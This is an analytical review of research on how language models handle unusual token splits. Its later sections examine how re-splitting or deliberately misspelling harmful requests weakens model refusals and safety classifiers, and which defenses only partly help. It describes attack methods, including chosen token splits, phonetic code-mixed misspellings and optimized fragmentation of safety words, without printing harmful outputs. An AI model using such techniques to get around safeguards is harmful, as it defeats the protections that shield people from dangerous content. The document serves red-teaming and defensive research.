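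If the closest embedding is that of "cats", the model has rebuilt the word from its parts. The closest embedding was the whole word's for more than 80% of the words at layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. The model seems to rebuild words in two steps. In the first two layers, the last piece draws heavily on the pieces before it through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Later, the feedforward parts, which process each token separately, add a representation of the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues observed this second step for 85% of the words they examined.

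Typos were harder for the model than unfamiliar splits. When the experimenters swapped, dropped or inserted a letter, the hidden state at the best layer matched the correctly spelled word in only about 40% of cases. This is some evidence that comparison B, which changes the text, disturbs a model more than comparison A, which changes only the split and keeps every letter in order.

A model may not use a word even when the word can be found in its hidden states. Yang and colleagues tested whether models do, using text split into characters. They first measured recovery, the share of a prompt's canonical tokens that appeared among the five closest matches to any hidden state in a layer. Recovery in the best layer ranged from 51.1% to 96.8%, depending on the model and benchmark. Random splits produced similar patterns.

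They then removed the recovered word from the hidden states and measured the effect on accuracy. If h is the hidden state of a character and w is the output embedding of the word it belongs to, the intervention is

h ← h − (h · w) w

which subtracts the part of h that points in the direction of w. (For the subtraction to be exact, w must have length 1.) Accuracy fell substantially when the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all when it began late. One weakness of this test is that each removal continued to the last layer, so an early start also meant more interference overall.

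Yang and colleagues partly addressed that concern with a second intervention. They stopped characters of the same canonical token from attending to one another in only the first five layers, and recovery dropped in every model. The early layers therefore seem to assemble characters into words.

Across model families, the share of tokens a model recovers doesn't predict how much accuracy it loses. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 53.8% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Timing may explain part of this, since Llama-3.2-3B recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers and most of the rest too late to affect the answer. Within a family, models with stronger recovery in the early layers lost less accuracy, but Yang and colleagues found no single architectural feature that explained the differences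 between families.

### Why instruction-tuned models answer fluently

All three models in Zheng and colleagues' main experiment were instruction-tuned. Base models, which have only been pretrained, respond to the same prompts with near-gibberish. When asked for a recipe in text split into characters, one base model began its answer with "I aam glade tio hear". The base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 scored at most 0.317 on a 0-to-1 measure of the share of common English words in their output. Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example instructions and responses.

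The garbled answers were often relevant to the question, so Zheng and colleagues suspected that base models understand the text but read it as full of misspellings. They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B. When they asked the model to repeat a re-split word and correct any typos, the base version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. When they showed it a re-split word next to a real misspelling and asked which contained the mistake, the two versions scored 48.2% and 55.8%, about as well as guessing.

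This fits their explanation. A base model continues whatever text it receives, including apparent spelling mistakes, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to write a clean response however the request is written.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, in several ways to find which part of the training matters. After normal fine-tuning, its spelling score on re-split prompts was 0.786. Without any template to separate instruction from response, the score was 0.0698. A plain template with the labels "Question" and "Answer" worked about as well as the usual chat template. When the training text was one passage cut in two, the score was 0.181 even with a chat template. The model apparently needs to learn that the response is a separate turn, not a continuation of the request.

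So instruction tuning seems to teach models to respond fluently to text they could mostly understand already. It also follows that a model may process a re-split request much like a badly typed one, even though the text contains no errors.

### Training on random splits

If models struggle with splits they never saw in training, an obvious remedy is to include such splits in training. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. They fine-tuned Llama-1b, a model of about one billion parameters, on Language Game, a set of multiple-choice questions about the letters inside words, such as how often a letter occurs.

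One version of the model was fine-tuned only on canonical splits. Other versions were fine-tuned on random splits, with the number of extra cuts set to a fixed proportion of the number of canonical tokens. At a proportion of 0.5, for example, a question of 20 tokens gets 10 extra cuts. The last column of the table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the test questions were split uniformly at random.

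| Splits in fine-tuning | Proportion of cuts | Canonical accuracy | Change when re-split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |

With enough random cuts in training, the loss almost disappeared, and accuracy on canonical text did not fall. The two methods of making these cuts differ in which splits they can produce. StochasTok, an existing method, repeatedly cuts one token into two that are also in the vocabulary, so it can't turn "revolution" into re + vol + ution if neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token. Uniform-K, which Steger and colleagues introduced, chooses with equal probability among all splits at a given distance from the canonical one, including those that cross canonical boundaries.

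The difference mattered more in the worst case. For each question, Steger and colleagues searched for a split that would make the model choose a wrong answer. The canonically fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, compared with about 64% under random splits. The model trained with Uniform-K still got 69.6% right. Average accuracy on random splits is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform when someone deliberately searches for splits that cause errors.

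Other ways of exposing a model to random splits helped less. Random splits in pretraining alone made a 50-million-parameter model only mildly more robust. Steger and colleagues placed ten solved examples in Llama-8b's prompt. Re-splitting the question lowered the model's accuracy on Language Game from 83.9% to 70.3% when the examples were split canonically, but only from 85.0% to 81.7% when they were split randomly. Randomly split examples helped less on general multiple-choice benchmarks.

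The fine-tuning results come from small models and questions about letters, where the split directly affects the answer. A 30-point loss is probably not typical of other subjects. But safety training is also a form of fine-tuning, so the result gives some support to Geh and colleagues' hypothesis that a non-canonical split can undo safety training.

### Unfamiliar splits in models' own output

Models sometimes generate non-canonical text themselves, although their training text contains none. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, explain that the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so every non-canonical sequence has some chance, usually tiny, of appearing.

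For unusual words, a model can be more likely to produce a non-canonical split than the canonical one. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* reports that, given the word "tongueless", Gemma assigns a probability of 0.518 to the split tongue + less and only 0.474 to the canonical split. Tongue + less is also the split that makes sense to an English speaker. In text that the models generated freely, most non-canonical sequences were in code or in languages other than English.

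The best measurements come from Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*. They were interested in billing because a customer who pays per token can pay different prices for identical text. They gave models short Wikipedia passages to translate, rephrase or correct, and ran each prompt 100 times. The table shows the share of outputs with at least one non-canonical split.

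| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing English | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Correcting English spelling | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| Translating into German | 6.1% | 17.6% |
| Translating into Turkish | 27.6% | 44.4% |

How often models produce non-canonical splits depends heavily on the task and the language. Spelling correction may produce more of them because the model copies fragments of a misspelled word while it repairs the rest, but that is a guess. The rate also rises with the length of the output. Chatzi and colleagues proved that once an output departs from the canonical split, no later token can make the whole sequence canonical again. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of causing a departure, a 1,000-token output would have about a 10% chance of containing one (1 − 0.9999^1000).

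Commercial models also produce non-canonical tokenizations. Chatzi and colleagues found identical German outputs with different token counts from GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They found no such pairs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although some of its outputs (fewer than 1%) were non-canonical. For some of these models, the companies disclose only token counts, so the measured rates are lower bounds.

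In preliminary results posted on a research forum, the rate was between 0 and 5% of tokens, not of outputs, depending on the context. The posters disagree about whether it falls as models get larger. One of them got small models to write "keyboard" as key + board by asking for the two words with no space between them.

A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an unusual split becomes part of the context for everything that follows. In longer German translations by GPT-4o-mini, 88% of words that first appeared with a non-canonical split kept that split in all later occurrences. Unusual splits don't appear to harm performance on ordinary tasks much. When Chatzi and colleagues restricted models to canonical output, quality stayed about the same or fell slightly. For translation into German, Llama's average score was 0.72 without the restriction and 0.70 with it.

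## Whether refusals hold when the same text is split differently

Models can mostly follow a request whose text is split into unfamiliar tokens, but they don't necessarily refuse a harmful request split that way. Early evidence came from work on defenses against attacks that add an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested whether re-splitting the text with BPE-dropout would disrupt these strings. It made the attacks less successful on two of three models, Vicuna and Guanaco. But it also made harmful requests more likely to succeed without an attack, and re-split requests to Guanaco succeeded about as often with the attack string as without it. The paper concluded that training had taught these models to refuse properly tokenized requests, but not re-split ones.

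Geh and colleagues studied this effect directly two years later. They used comparison A (same text, same model, different split) on three small open models: Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion).

### Distance from the canonical split

To measure how unusual a split is, Geh and colleagues count the tokens that someone would have to insert to turn the canonical split into the new one. Deleting tokens costs nothing. The table shows some distances for "penguin", which has the canonical split p + enguin. (The second row assumes that "eng" is a token.)

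| New split | Kept | Inserted | Distance | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| peng + uin | nothing | peng, uin | 2 | 1 |
| p + eng + uin | p | eng, uin | 2 | 1.5 |
| p + e + n + g + u + i + n | p | six letters | 6 | 3.5 |

Unlike the length ratio, the distance reflects a boundary shift that adds no tokens. The largest possible distance for this word is six. Geh and colleagues divide each distance by the maximum for the text, so that long and short texts share a scale from 0 to 1. Deletions don't count toward the distance because, if they did, there would be no known fast way to draw random splits at a given distance.

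Most splits of a text lie near the middle of this scale, so a random draw would rarely produce one close to the canonical split. Geh and colleagues therefore drew splits separately at each distance. They first tested understanding with 15 multiple-choice questions, such as how many eggs are in a carton of a dozen, using 128 splits per distance. Accuracy fell gradually as distance from the canonical split grew.

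### Random splits of a single request

To test refusals, Geh and colleagues took one request for malicious software and drew 16 random splits of it at each distance from the canonical split. They sampled 32 answers from the model for each split, or 512 per distance, and scored them from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. Scores were generally lowest at the canonical split.

Llama 3's scores rose with distance from the canonical split and then fell, while OLMo 2's seemed to keep rising. Geh and colleagues don't describe a trend for Gemma 2 beyond its low scores at the canonical split. They suggest that Llama 3 gradually loses the meaning of the request as the split moves further from the canonical one, while OLMo 2 retains it better. That would fit the models' sizes, although OLMo 2 was the least robust of the three similar-sized models that Zheng and colleagues tested.

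StrongREJECT scores combine a model's willingness to answer with its ability to answer well, so the mean score could rise and then fall with distance from the canonical split even if refusals became steadily rarer. Suppose a model answers 10% of the time near the canonical split, 50% at a middle distance and 80% at the far end, while the average quality of those answers drops from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.2. The mean scores would be 0.08, 0.30 and 0.16. The drop from 0.30 to 0.16 would come from confused answers, not more refusals.

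These results all come from a single request, with 512 answers at each distance. Another request could produce a different curve, especially if the refusal depends on one or two key words.

### Chosen splits of 665 requests

The wider test used three collections of harmful requests, mostly in English: AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and MasterKey (45). For each request, Geh and colleagues chose a split that favored a harmful answer, rather than splitting at random as before, and then generated 32 answers. The table shows the mean StrongREJECT score with the canonical split, then with the chosen split.

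| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | MasterKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B) | 0.023 → 0.275 | 0.176 → 0.517 | 0.272 → 0.451 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.020 → 0.150 | 0.042 → 0.104 | 0.219 → 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.015 → 0.214 | 0.036 → 0.238 | 0.231 → 0.370 |

The scores rose in all nine cases. The letters of each request stayed the same, so the change in tokens must be the cause. Each score is the average over all 32 answers rather than the best one, so the canonical and chosen splits had the same number of attempts.

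A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the answers' harmfulness on a five-level scale, and its ratings help show whether these means come from a few full answers or many weak ones. On AdvBench, the share of answers with the highest rating rose from 1.1% to 23.7% for Llama 3, from 0.6% to 6.1% for Gemma 2 and from 0.3% to 10.8% for OLMo 2. Llama 3's mean therefore probably comes from full answers in a minority of attempts. Gemma 2 seems to have given mostly partial answers, and on the Malicious collection only 1.4% of its answers got the highest rating.

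The MasterKey results are less certain than their published standard errors suggest. The standard error for Gemma 2's canonical score is 0.0063, so small that the calculation must have treated all 1,440 answers as independent. But the 32 answers to each request tend to resemble one another. If they were identical, the true standard error would be about 5.7 (√32) times as large, and Gemma 2's rise from 0.219 to 0.290 could easily be chance. The rises on AdvBench are far too large for this correction to matter.

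A more important limitation is that the table compares canonical splits only with chosen ones, so it doesn't show how often a random split would weaken a refusal. The difference between random and chosen splits could be large, as it was when Steger and colleagues compared random splits with the worst ones. The evidence on random splits is the single request above and the BPE-dropout result from 2023.

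Geh and colleagues also found that safety classifiers, which screen requests for a chat model, missed more harmful requests when given the chosen splits.

### Is safety training too small to cover other splits?

The models understood the re-split requests well enough to answer them but often failed to refuse. Geh and colleagues attribute this to the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining covers so much text that models can understand words under many splits, including ones that never appeared in the training data. Safety training comes later and uses comparatively little data, so its effects may stay close to the canonical splits. They suggest that a full solution might require making safety part of pretraining.

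The claim about meaning has good support. Zheng and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 recognized re-split words almost as well as the instruction-tuned version, so most of this ability must come from pretraining.

The claim about safety training is harder to defend, because other kinds of later training do carry over to unfamiliar splits. Instruction tuning also uses far less data than pretraining, and normally only canonical splits, yet it teaches models to respond fluently to re-split requests. Ghosh and Jyothi found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, each repeated 30 times in its canonical split. Average accuracy across 27 languages rose by 2.9 percentage points on canonical test questions and by 1.9 points on randomly split ones, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over.

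Fluent answering may carry over to re-split text because it doesn't depend on what the request is about. The model only has to detect that the user's turn has ended, which the chat template marks with special tokens that re-splitting normally leaves unchanged. But to refuse, the model has to recognize the subject of the request from the re-split text.

Research on removing facts from models is a closer parallel, because it also depends on the model recognizing a subject. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, compared two ways of making Llama 3 stop giving a particular answer. When they edited only selected parts of the model, 32% of alternative splits still brought back the old answer, compared with 8% when they fine-tuned the whole model. The fine-tuning used a single prompt for at most 25 steps, so very little training on the canonical split can affect most other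 splits. How much of the model the training changes may matter more than how much data it uses. However, removing a fact differs from teaching a model to refuse a whole category of requests.

Re-splitting could also weaken refusals just by making the text harder for the model to read, which wouldn't depend on safety training. A model may need fairly clear signs that a request is harmful before it refuses, but only a rough indication of the topic to begin an answer. If this explanation is right, misspellings should have a similar effect, since models tend to treat re-split words as misspelled ones.

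### An experiment that could decide

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving copies of the same base model different safety training. Several copies would be trained on canonically split examples, each with a larger set than the last. Another copy would be trained on the smallest set, split randomly. The experimenter would then compare each copy's refusal rates on canonical and random splits of new harmful requests. Harmless questions on the same subjects, split the same way, would test how well each copy understood the text.

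If the problem is too little data, the gap between the two refusal rates should shrink as the canonical training set grows. If the problem is a lack of varied splits in training, the small, randomly split set should close the gap without additional examples. If re-splitting mainly makes text harder for the model to interpret, refusals should fail mostly on subjects where the model also misinterprets harmless questions, and more canonical safety training should help little.

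Another useful test would be to train a model in a harmless habit, such as ending every answer about birds with a fixed phrase, and then split the questions into different tokens. If the habit disappeared, the weakness would extend beyond safety training to any behavior that a model learns from a little data and that depends on the subject of a request.

A version that takes less compute could use OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, whose checkpoints from successive stages of training are available. Zheng and colleagues used these checkpoints to find the stage at which fluent answers appear. They didn't measure refusals, but measuring them on the same checkpoints could show whether the gap in refusals appears with the first safety examples and whether later stages narrow it.

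### Who can send an unfamiliar split

Geh and colleagues acknowledge that the attack doesn't work on closed models that accept only text, because choosing a split requires direct access to a model's input. The attack remains possible on open-weight models and on services that accept token numbers. Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing, so for open models, re-splitting adds less risk than readers might infer from the scores alone.

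Researchers can overlook this limit when they test other attacks, because many attack methods work directly on tokens. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for robustness research, includes a check that typed text can produce the token sequence. Earlier checks covered only the added string and missed merges at its edges. With the toy vocabulary from earlier, if a request ends in "u" and the added string starts with "n", the two letters are separate tokens when the strings are tokenized separately, but they merge into "un" in the combined text. Without this check, researchers could report a success that no user of a text-only service could reproduce.

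A service that accepts tokens can defend itself by turning them back into text and tokenizing that text canonically. Geh and colleagues object that this defense is imperfect because different tokens can spell the same string. For example, Gemma 2's vocabulary has two tokens for "q". They count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

This objection is weaker than it sounds. Whichever token for "q" the sender uses, the text contains an ordinary "q", which the tokenizer always turns into the same token. Re-encoding erases the sender's choice of token, as intended. The defense is needed only because the same text can be represented by more than one token sequence.

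The counts also exaggerate the problem. A group of n tokens with the same spelling forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one group of about 790 tokens would account for Llama 3's entire total. The tokens in such a group may each hold only some of a character's bytes, since software often displays all such fragments as the same replacement symbol. Re-encoding could garble a sequence that leaves a character incomplete, but this wouldn't affect an ordinary request in English.

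The defense has more serious limits. The developer of an open-weight model can't force anyone to apply the defense, and Geh and colleagues note that some customers need token-level access for tasks such as fine-tuning. Re-encoding a request also doesn't remove unusual splits in the model's own output, which the model reads as it continues writing. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that safety training might not carry over to such text, including the reasoning a model writes before its answer. This is still a hypothesis, and these splits are accidental, not chosen to weaken a refusal.

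### Defenses in training and newer models

The 2023 study of BPE-dropout suggested fixing the weakness it found by using random splits during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to refuse re-split requests too. Tests of this idea have so far measured accuracy, not refusals, and the results are mixed. Steger and colleagues succeeded with 10,000 training questions, each split at random in ten ways.

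Ghosh and Jyothi had less success with Qwen3-8B. Training on 30 varied splits of each question raised its accuracy on random splits from 71.8% to 74.8%, but accuracy on canonical text rose by a similar amount. The relative loss from re-splitting therefore barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%, whereas the same amount of training on canonical splits alone raised it to 9.4%. The two experiments differ in several ways. Steger and colleagues tested their model on the same kind of letter puzzle it had trained on, while Ghosh and Jyothi trained only in English and averaged their results over 27 languages.

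Training a model to refuse many splits of harmful requests may also make it refuse harmless requests on related subjects. Baser and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they extended their edits to cover splits that still brought back the old answer. The share of such splits fell from 32% to 4%, but the unwanted changes to related facts became 8.6 times as large. A test of this defense should therefore include harmless requests on related subjects.

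The three models that Geh and colleagues tested are now old and were small even for their time. Replications on models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi noted that the effect on refusals had been shown only in English.

Ghosh and Jyothi's own results show that somewhat newer models still have trouble with unfamiliar splits. Averaged over 27 languages and six tasks, random splits lowered performance by 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 9.9% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 23.8% for the older Llama-3.1-8B. On a set of science questions, most of the loss remained when they used only splits with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one, so longer input can't be the main cause. The position of the boundaries, or their unfamiliarity, must matter too.

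Larger models again lost less. On math problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 21.1% and the 14-billion-parameter version lost 16.2%. If refusals now fail because re-split text is hard to read, better reading could make them more reliable. But if safety training is tied to canonical splits, a more capable model would simply give better answers to the harmful requests it fails to refuse.

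## Misspelled requests that break up key words

Someone who can only send text to a model can still change how the tokenizer splits a word by misspelling it. A misspelled word usually has no token of its own, so the tokenizer breaks it into pieces. With the toy vocabulary from earlier, "hug" is one token, while "hgu" becomes h + g + u.

If a model refuses a request partly because it recognizes certain words, such as the name of a weapon, breaking up those words could weaken the refusal. Two studies used comparison B, which changes both the text and how it is split into tokens, and attributed weaker refusals to tokenization. Both measured large effects, but their evidence about the cause is less convincing because a misspelled word differs from the original in more than its tokens.

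### Phonetic spelling in a mixture of Hindi and English

People who text in two languages often write both in the Latin alphabet and spell words by ear, writing "dezain" for "design", for example. In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests written this way. They rewrote 460 prompts, covering 23 categories of harm, as hypothetical scenarios in English. They made a second version of each in mixed Hindi and English, and a third in which they also misspelled the sensitive words by hand.

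Each model answered every prompt at six temperatures. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was relevant to the original request, and human annotators largely agreed. The table shows the attack success rates, followed by the share of non-refusal answers to the phonetic version that were relevant.

| Model | English | Mixture | Mixture, phonetic spelling | Relevant answers (phonetic) |
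|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Llama and GPT-4o-mini became more likely to give harmful answers at each step, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Almost all of their answers were relevant, so the models evidently understood the requests they failed to refuse.

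Gemma's success rate fell at the last step, and the relevance of its answers fell from 0.89 to 0.65. The model may have misread the requests too badly to give harmful answers, rather than refusing more often. Mistral already answered most of the harmful requests when they were written in plain English, so there were few refusals for the misspellings to prevent.

About half of Llama's increase, and more than a third of GPT-4o-mini's, came from mixing Hindi with English, before any words were misspelled. This part of the effect isn't specific to Hindi. Aswal and Jaiswal also tested an existing method that mixes words from many languages without deliberate misspellings. On the same scenarios, its success rates were 0.31 for Llama and 0.23 for GPT-4o-mini, close to those for the Hindi-English mixture, although the answers were much less relevant.

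The last step also changed more than the spelling in at least one case. In one prompt that Aswal and Jaiswal print in all three versions, the words for "use", "specific" and "purpose" changed from English to Hindi between the second and third versions, as did one of the sensitive words. Some of the increase at the last step could therefore come from the additional Hindi, although in another example they print, only the key terms changed.

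The effect of misspelling also depended on the rest of the prompt. Aswal and Jaiswal repeated the test with four jailbreak templates, which are stock instructions meant to get around refusals. Phonetic spelling produced no significant increase over the correctly spelled mixture with any template in any model. Results also varied between image generators. Google's Nano Banana Pro produced harmful images more often for the mixture than for plain English, and more often still with phonetic spelling, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced them less often for the mixture.

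### Tracing the lost refusals inside Llama

To find out why refusals failed, Aswal and Jaiswal examined Llama-3-8B with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to an output. It moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline x′ to the real input x and measures how the output F responds along the way:

contribution of part i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂F/∂x_i along the path)

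The output was a refusal beginning with words such as "I cannot provide". In the English version and the correctly spelled mixture, words such as "hate" and "speech" contributed strongly to the refusal, even when measured at layer 16 of 32. In the phonetic version, the tokenizer broke the sensitive words into harmless-looking fragments, which contributed little. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that fragmentation keeps sensitive words from triggering a refusal.

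The method may exaggerate this drop. The contributions add up to the total difference F(x) − F(x′), so a word split into several pieces has its contribution divided among them. Aswal and Jaiswal discarded any token with a score between −0.20 and 0.20. If a word's total contribution of 0.75 were divided equally among five pieces, each would score 0.15 and the word would disappear from the results. Adding up the scores of each word's pieces before comparing would avoid this.

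The analysis also included only prompts for which the correctly spelled mixture had a success rate of at most 0.33 and the phonetic version had a success rate of at least 0.5. This selection favors a contrast between the two versions. In the printed prompt, the word that broke into the most pieces was a Hindi translation, not a misspelling.

Sensitive words can lose influence without being misspelled. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) compared English requests with versions that mixed English into ten other languages. On requests that weren't specific to one culture, Mistral-7B's average rate of harmful answers rose from 18% to 72%. In one Hindi example, the influence score of the word "deface" fell from 0.79 to 0.28. The word was spelled the same way in both versions and presumably had the same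 tokens, so the change in the surrounding language was enough to reduce its influence.

Aswal and Jaiswal then looked for the layer at which the model starts to represent the phonetic prompts differently. At each layer, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier on the model's hidden states) to tell harmful English prompts from harmless ones. They tested the same probes on phonetic prompts, where guessing would be about 50% accurate.

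| Layers of Llama-3-8B | Accuracy on English | Accuracy on phonetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | about 99% | about 50% |
| 7 to 17 | about 99% | about 99% |
| 24 to 32 | about 99% | about 50% |

Aswal and Jaiswal interpret this as a boundary at layer 17. Up to that point, Llama represents harmful phonetic prompts much like harmful English ones, which would explain why it understands them. In the later layers, which earlier research associates with refusals, the resemblance disappears.

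That is a reasonable reading, but a probe that fails in the late layers shows only that the rule it learned from English no longer works. The model could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in some other way. The probes were also about 99% accurate on English at the embedding layer, before the model had processed anything, so vocabulary alone must be enough to separate the two sets. The probes may be detecting a prompt's topic or style rather than the model's judgment that it is harmful.

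Aswal and Jaiswal didn't test the probes on the correctly spelled mixture, which is the bigger gap for the question of tokenization. If the probes also failed there, the cause would be the Hindi rather than the misspellings.

### Misspellings chosen to break up safety words

Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests in English, to avoid mixing languages. They tested five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. They used an optimization method to alter characters in ways that broke up the words that matter for safety but kept the requests readable to people.

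They first checked the token with which each model would begin its answer, since the first token often indicates whether the model will refuse. Among requests that the models had originally refused, the alterations flipped this signal from refusal to compliance in 80 to 100% of cases. Only 48% of those flips led to a harmful answer (29 to 65% across models). Overall, between 38% and 48% of the refused requests got a harmful answer (0.80 × 0.48 = 0.38).

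Even this estimate is rough. Li, Liu and Wu compared three judges and found that the absolute rates could differ by 18 percentage points, although all three ranked the results in the same order.

These rates don't show what ordinary typos do, because the method searched for effective misspellings. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, added ordinary typing errors to harmful requests for three models and compared 294 pairs of answers. The decision to refuse changed in 27 pairs, toward compliance in 15 and toward refusal in 12, a split that chance could easily produce. The changes toward compliance were concentrated in the most heavily misspelled text.

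Ordinary misspellings also seem to have a limited effect on at least one larger model. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, includes misspellings among 20 ways of rewording a harmful request. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested 17 systems on all 20 rewordings. One of the systems, GPT-5.5, fulfilled 17.0% of the original requests and 26.1% of those reworded in slang, which was the most effective rewording for that model. Misspellings therefore can't have raised its rate by more than about 9 points, though a search for the most effective misspelling of each request might have raised it further.

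Li, Liu and Wu also altered selected words to test which ones matter, and found that the disruption came from the safety-related ones. This is good evidence that refusals weaken mainly because particular words are damaged, rather than because the text is generally untidy. But altering a safety-related word changes both its letters and its tokens, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

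They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which values change the outcome. For example, an experimenter can copy values from a run on the correctly spelled request into a run on the misspelled one and check whether the refusal returns. They located the disrupted signal in roughly the last 30% of the layers. Aswal and Jaiswal's probes did no better than chance over a similar range in Llama-3-8B, the last nine of 32 layers.

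The agreement suggests that both kinds of misspelling affect a late stage of processing, after the model has processed much of the request's meaning. It provides little evidence about whether tokenization is the cause, since unfamiliar spelling could cause a failure in the same layers. Values near the end of the model are also close to its final decision, so copying them may restore a refusal whatever caused it to fail.

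Li, Liu and Wu searched 30,000 examples from three public alignment training datasets for fragmented prompts and found none. To check the search, they planted fragmented prompts, and it caught at least 99% of those that were as strongly fragmented as the ones in the attacks.

This supports the idea that models never learn to refuse such text, although the developers of these models may have used datasets that differ from these three. However, a dataset with no heavily fragmented words probably has few heavily misspelled ones either, so its gaps would explain the weaker refusals equally well whether the cause was the fragmentation or the unfamiliar spelling.

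### Repairs by retraining

If safety training lacks misspelled prompts, adding them should help. Aswal and Jaiswal paired phonetic prompts with their English versions and trained Llama-3-8B to respond to both in the same way. They left the layers up to 17 unchanged and trained the rest toward two goals. One was to make the hidden states for the two versions similar. The other was to make the model's predictions similar, by reducing

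Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the probability of each possible next token after the English version, and q is its probability after the phonetic version. The sum is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical. The training used no examples labeled as refusals, but a model that refuses the English prompt learns to refuse the phonetic one too.

They tested the result on 521 other harmful prompts, which a fine-tuned model had converted to phonetic spelling.

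| Training goal | Attack success rate | Relevant answers |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Similar hidden states | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Similar predictions | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.91 |

In the separate results, training for similar hidden states made the probes work again in the late layers, but the success rate hardly fell and the answers became much less relevant. So restoring what the probes detect isn't enough to restore refusals. This suggests that the drop from 0.46 to 0.22 is not the causal evidence for the boundary at layer 17 that Aswal and Jaiswal describe.

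Training for similar predictions worked, but it probably would have worked whatever the original cause, because it directly teaches the model to answer phonetic prompts as it answers English ones. All three versions trained the same layers, so showing that the later layers are special would require comparing them with a model trained only on its earlier layers.

The relevance score leaves out refusals, so it wouldn't show whether the retrained model had started to refuse harmless requests.

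Li, Liu and Wu ran into this problem. They trained 55 versions of their models, using either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better response in each pair.

No DPO setting reliably stopped the attacks. The results were unstable across random seeds and pools of training prompts, even in the three model families where Li, Liu and Wu had ruled out pool size as an explanation. Supervised fine-tuning on fragmented prompts stopped the attacks in three of the five families, but only because those models became more likely to refuse requests in general, including harmless ones.

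A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0, so this metric alone can't distinguish that kind of global collapse from a selective repair. Li, Liu and Wu introduce Conv-Benign, which they call a "candidate paired diagnostic", to tell the two apart.

Their results don't rule out retraining, because they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small adjustment to them. Baser and colleagues found that fine-tuning a whole model carried over to other splits far better than editing selected parts of it, so more thorough training might do better here too. But adding fragmented prompts to the training data isn't enough by itself.

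### Separating the split from the spelling

Neither study isolates the effect of tokenization, because the misspelled words are also less familiar to the model. In Aswal and Jaiswal's prompts, the language changes as well.

Separating the effect of the split from the effect of the misspelling requires two more controls, a misspelling that adds no tokens and the correctly spelled word split into as many tokens as the misspelled version. The toy vocabulary gives an example of all four combinations of spelling and splitting.

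| | One token | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling | "hug": hug | "hug": h + u + g |
| Misspelling | "ug": ug | "hgu": h + g + u |

Comparing the two columns shows the effect of fragmentation, and comparing the two rows shows the effect of spelling. Suppose a model refused 95% of harmful requests whose key words were in the top left condition, 90% in the top right, 70% in the bottom left and 60% in the bottom right. Fragmentation would then lower the refusal rate by 5 to 10 points, and misspelling would lower it by 25 to 30. The studies described so far mostly compare the top left with the bottom right. In this example, that comparison would show a drop of 35 points but not that most of it came from the spelling.

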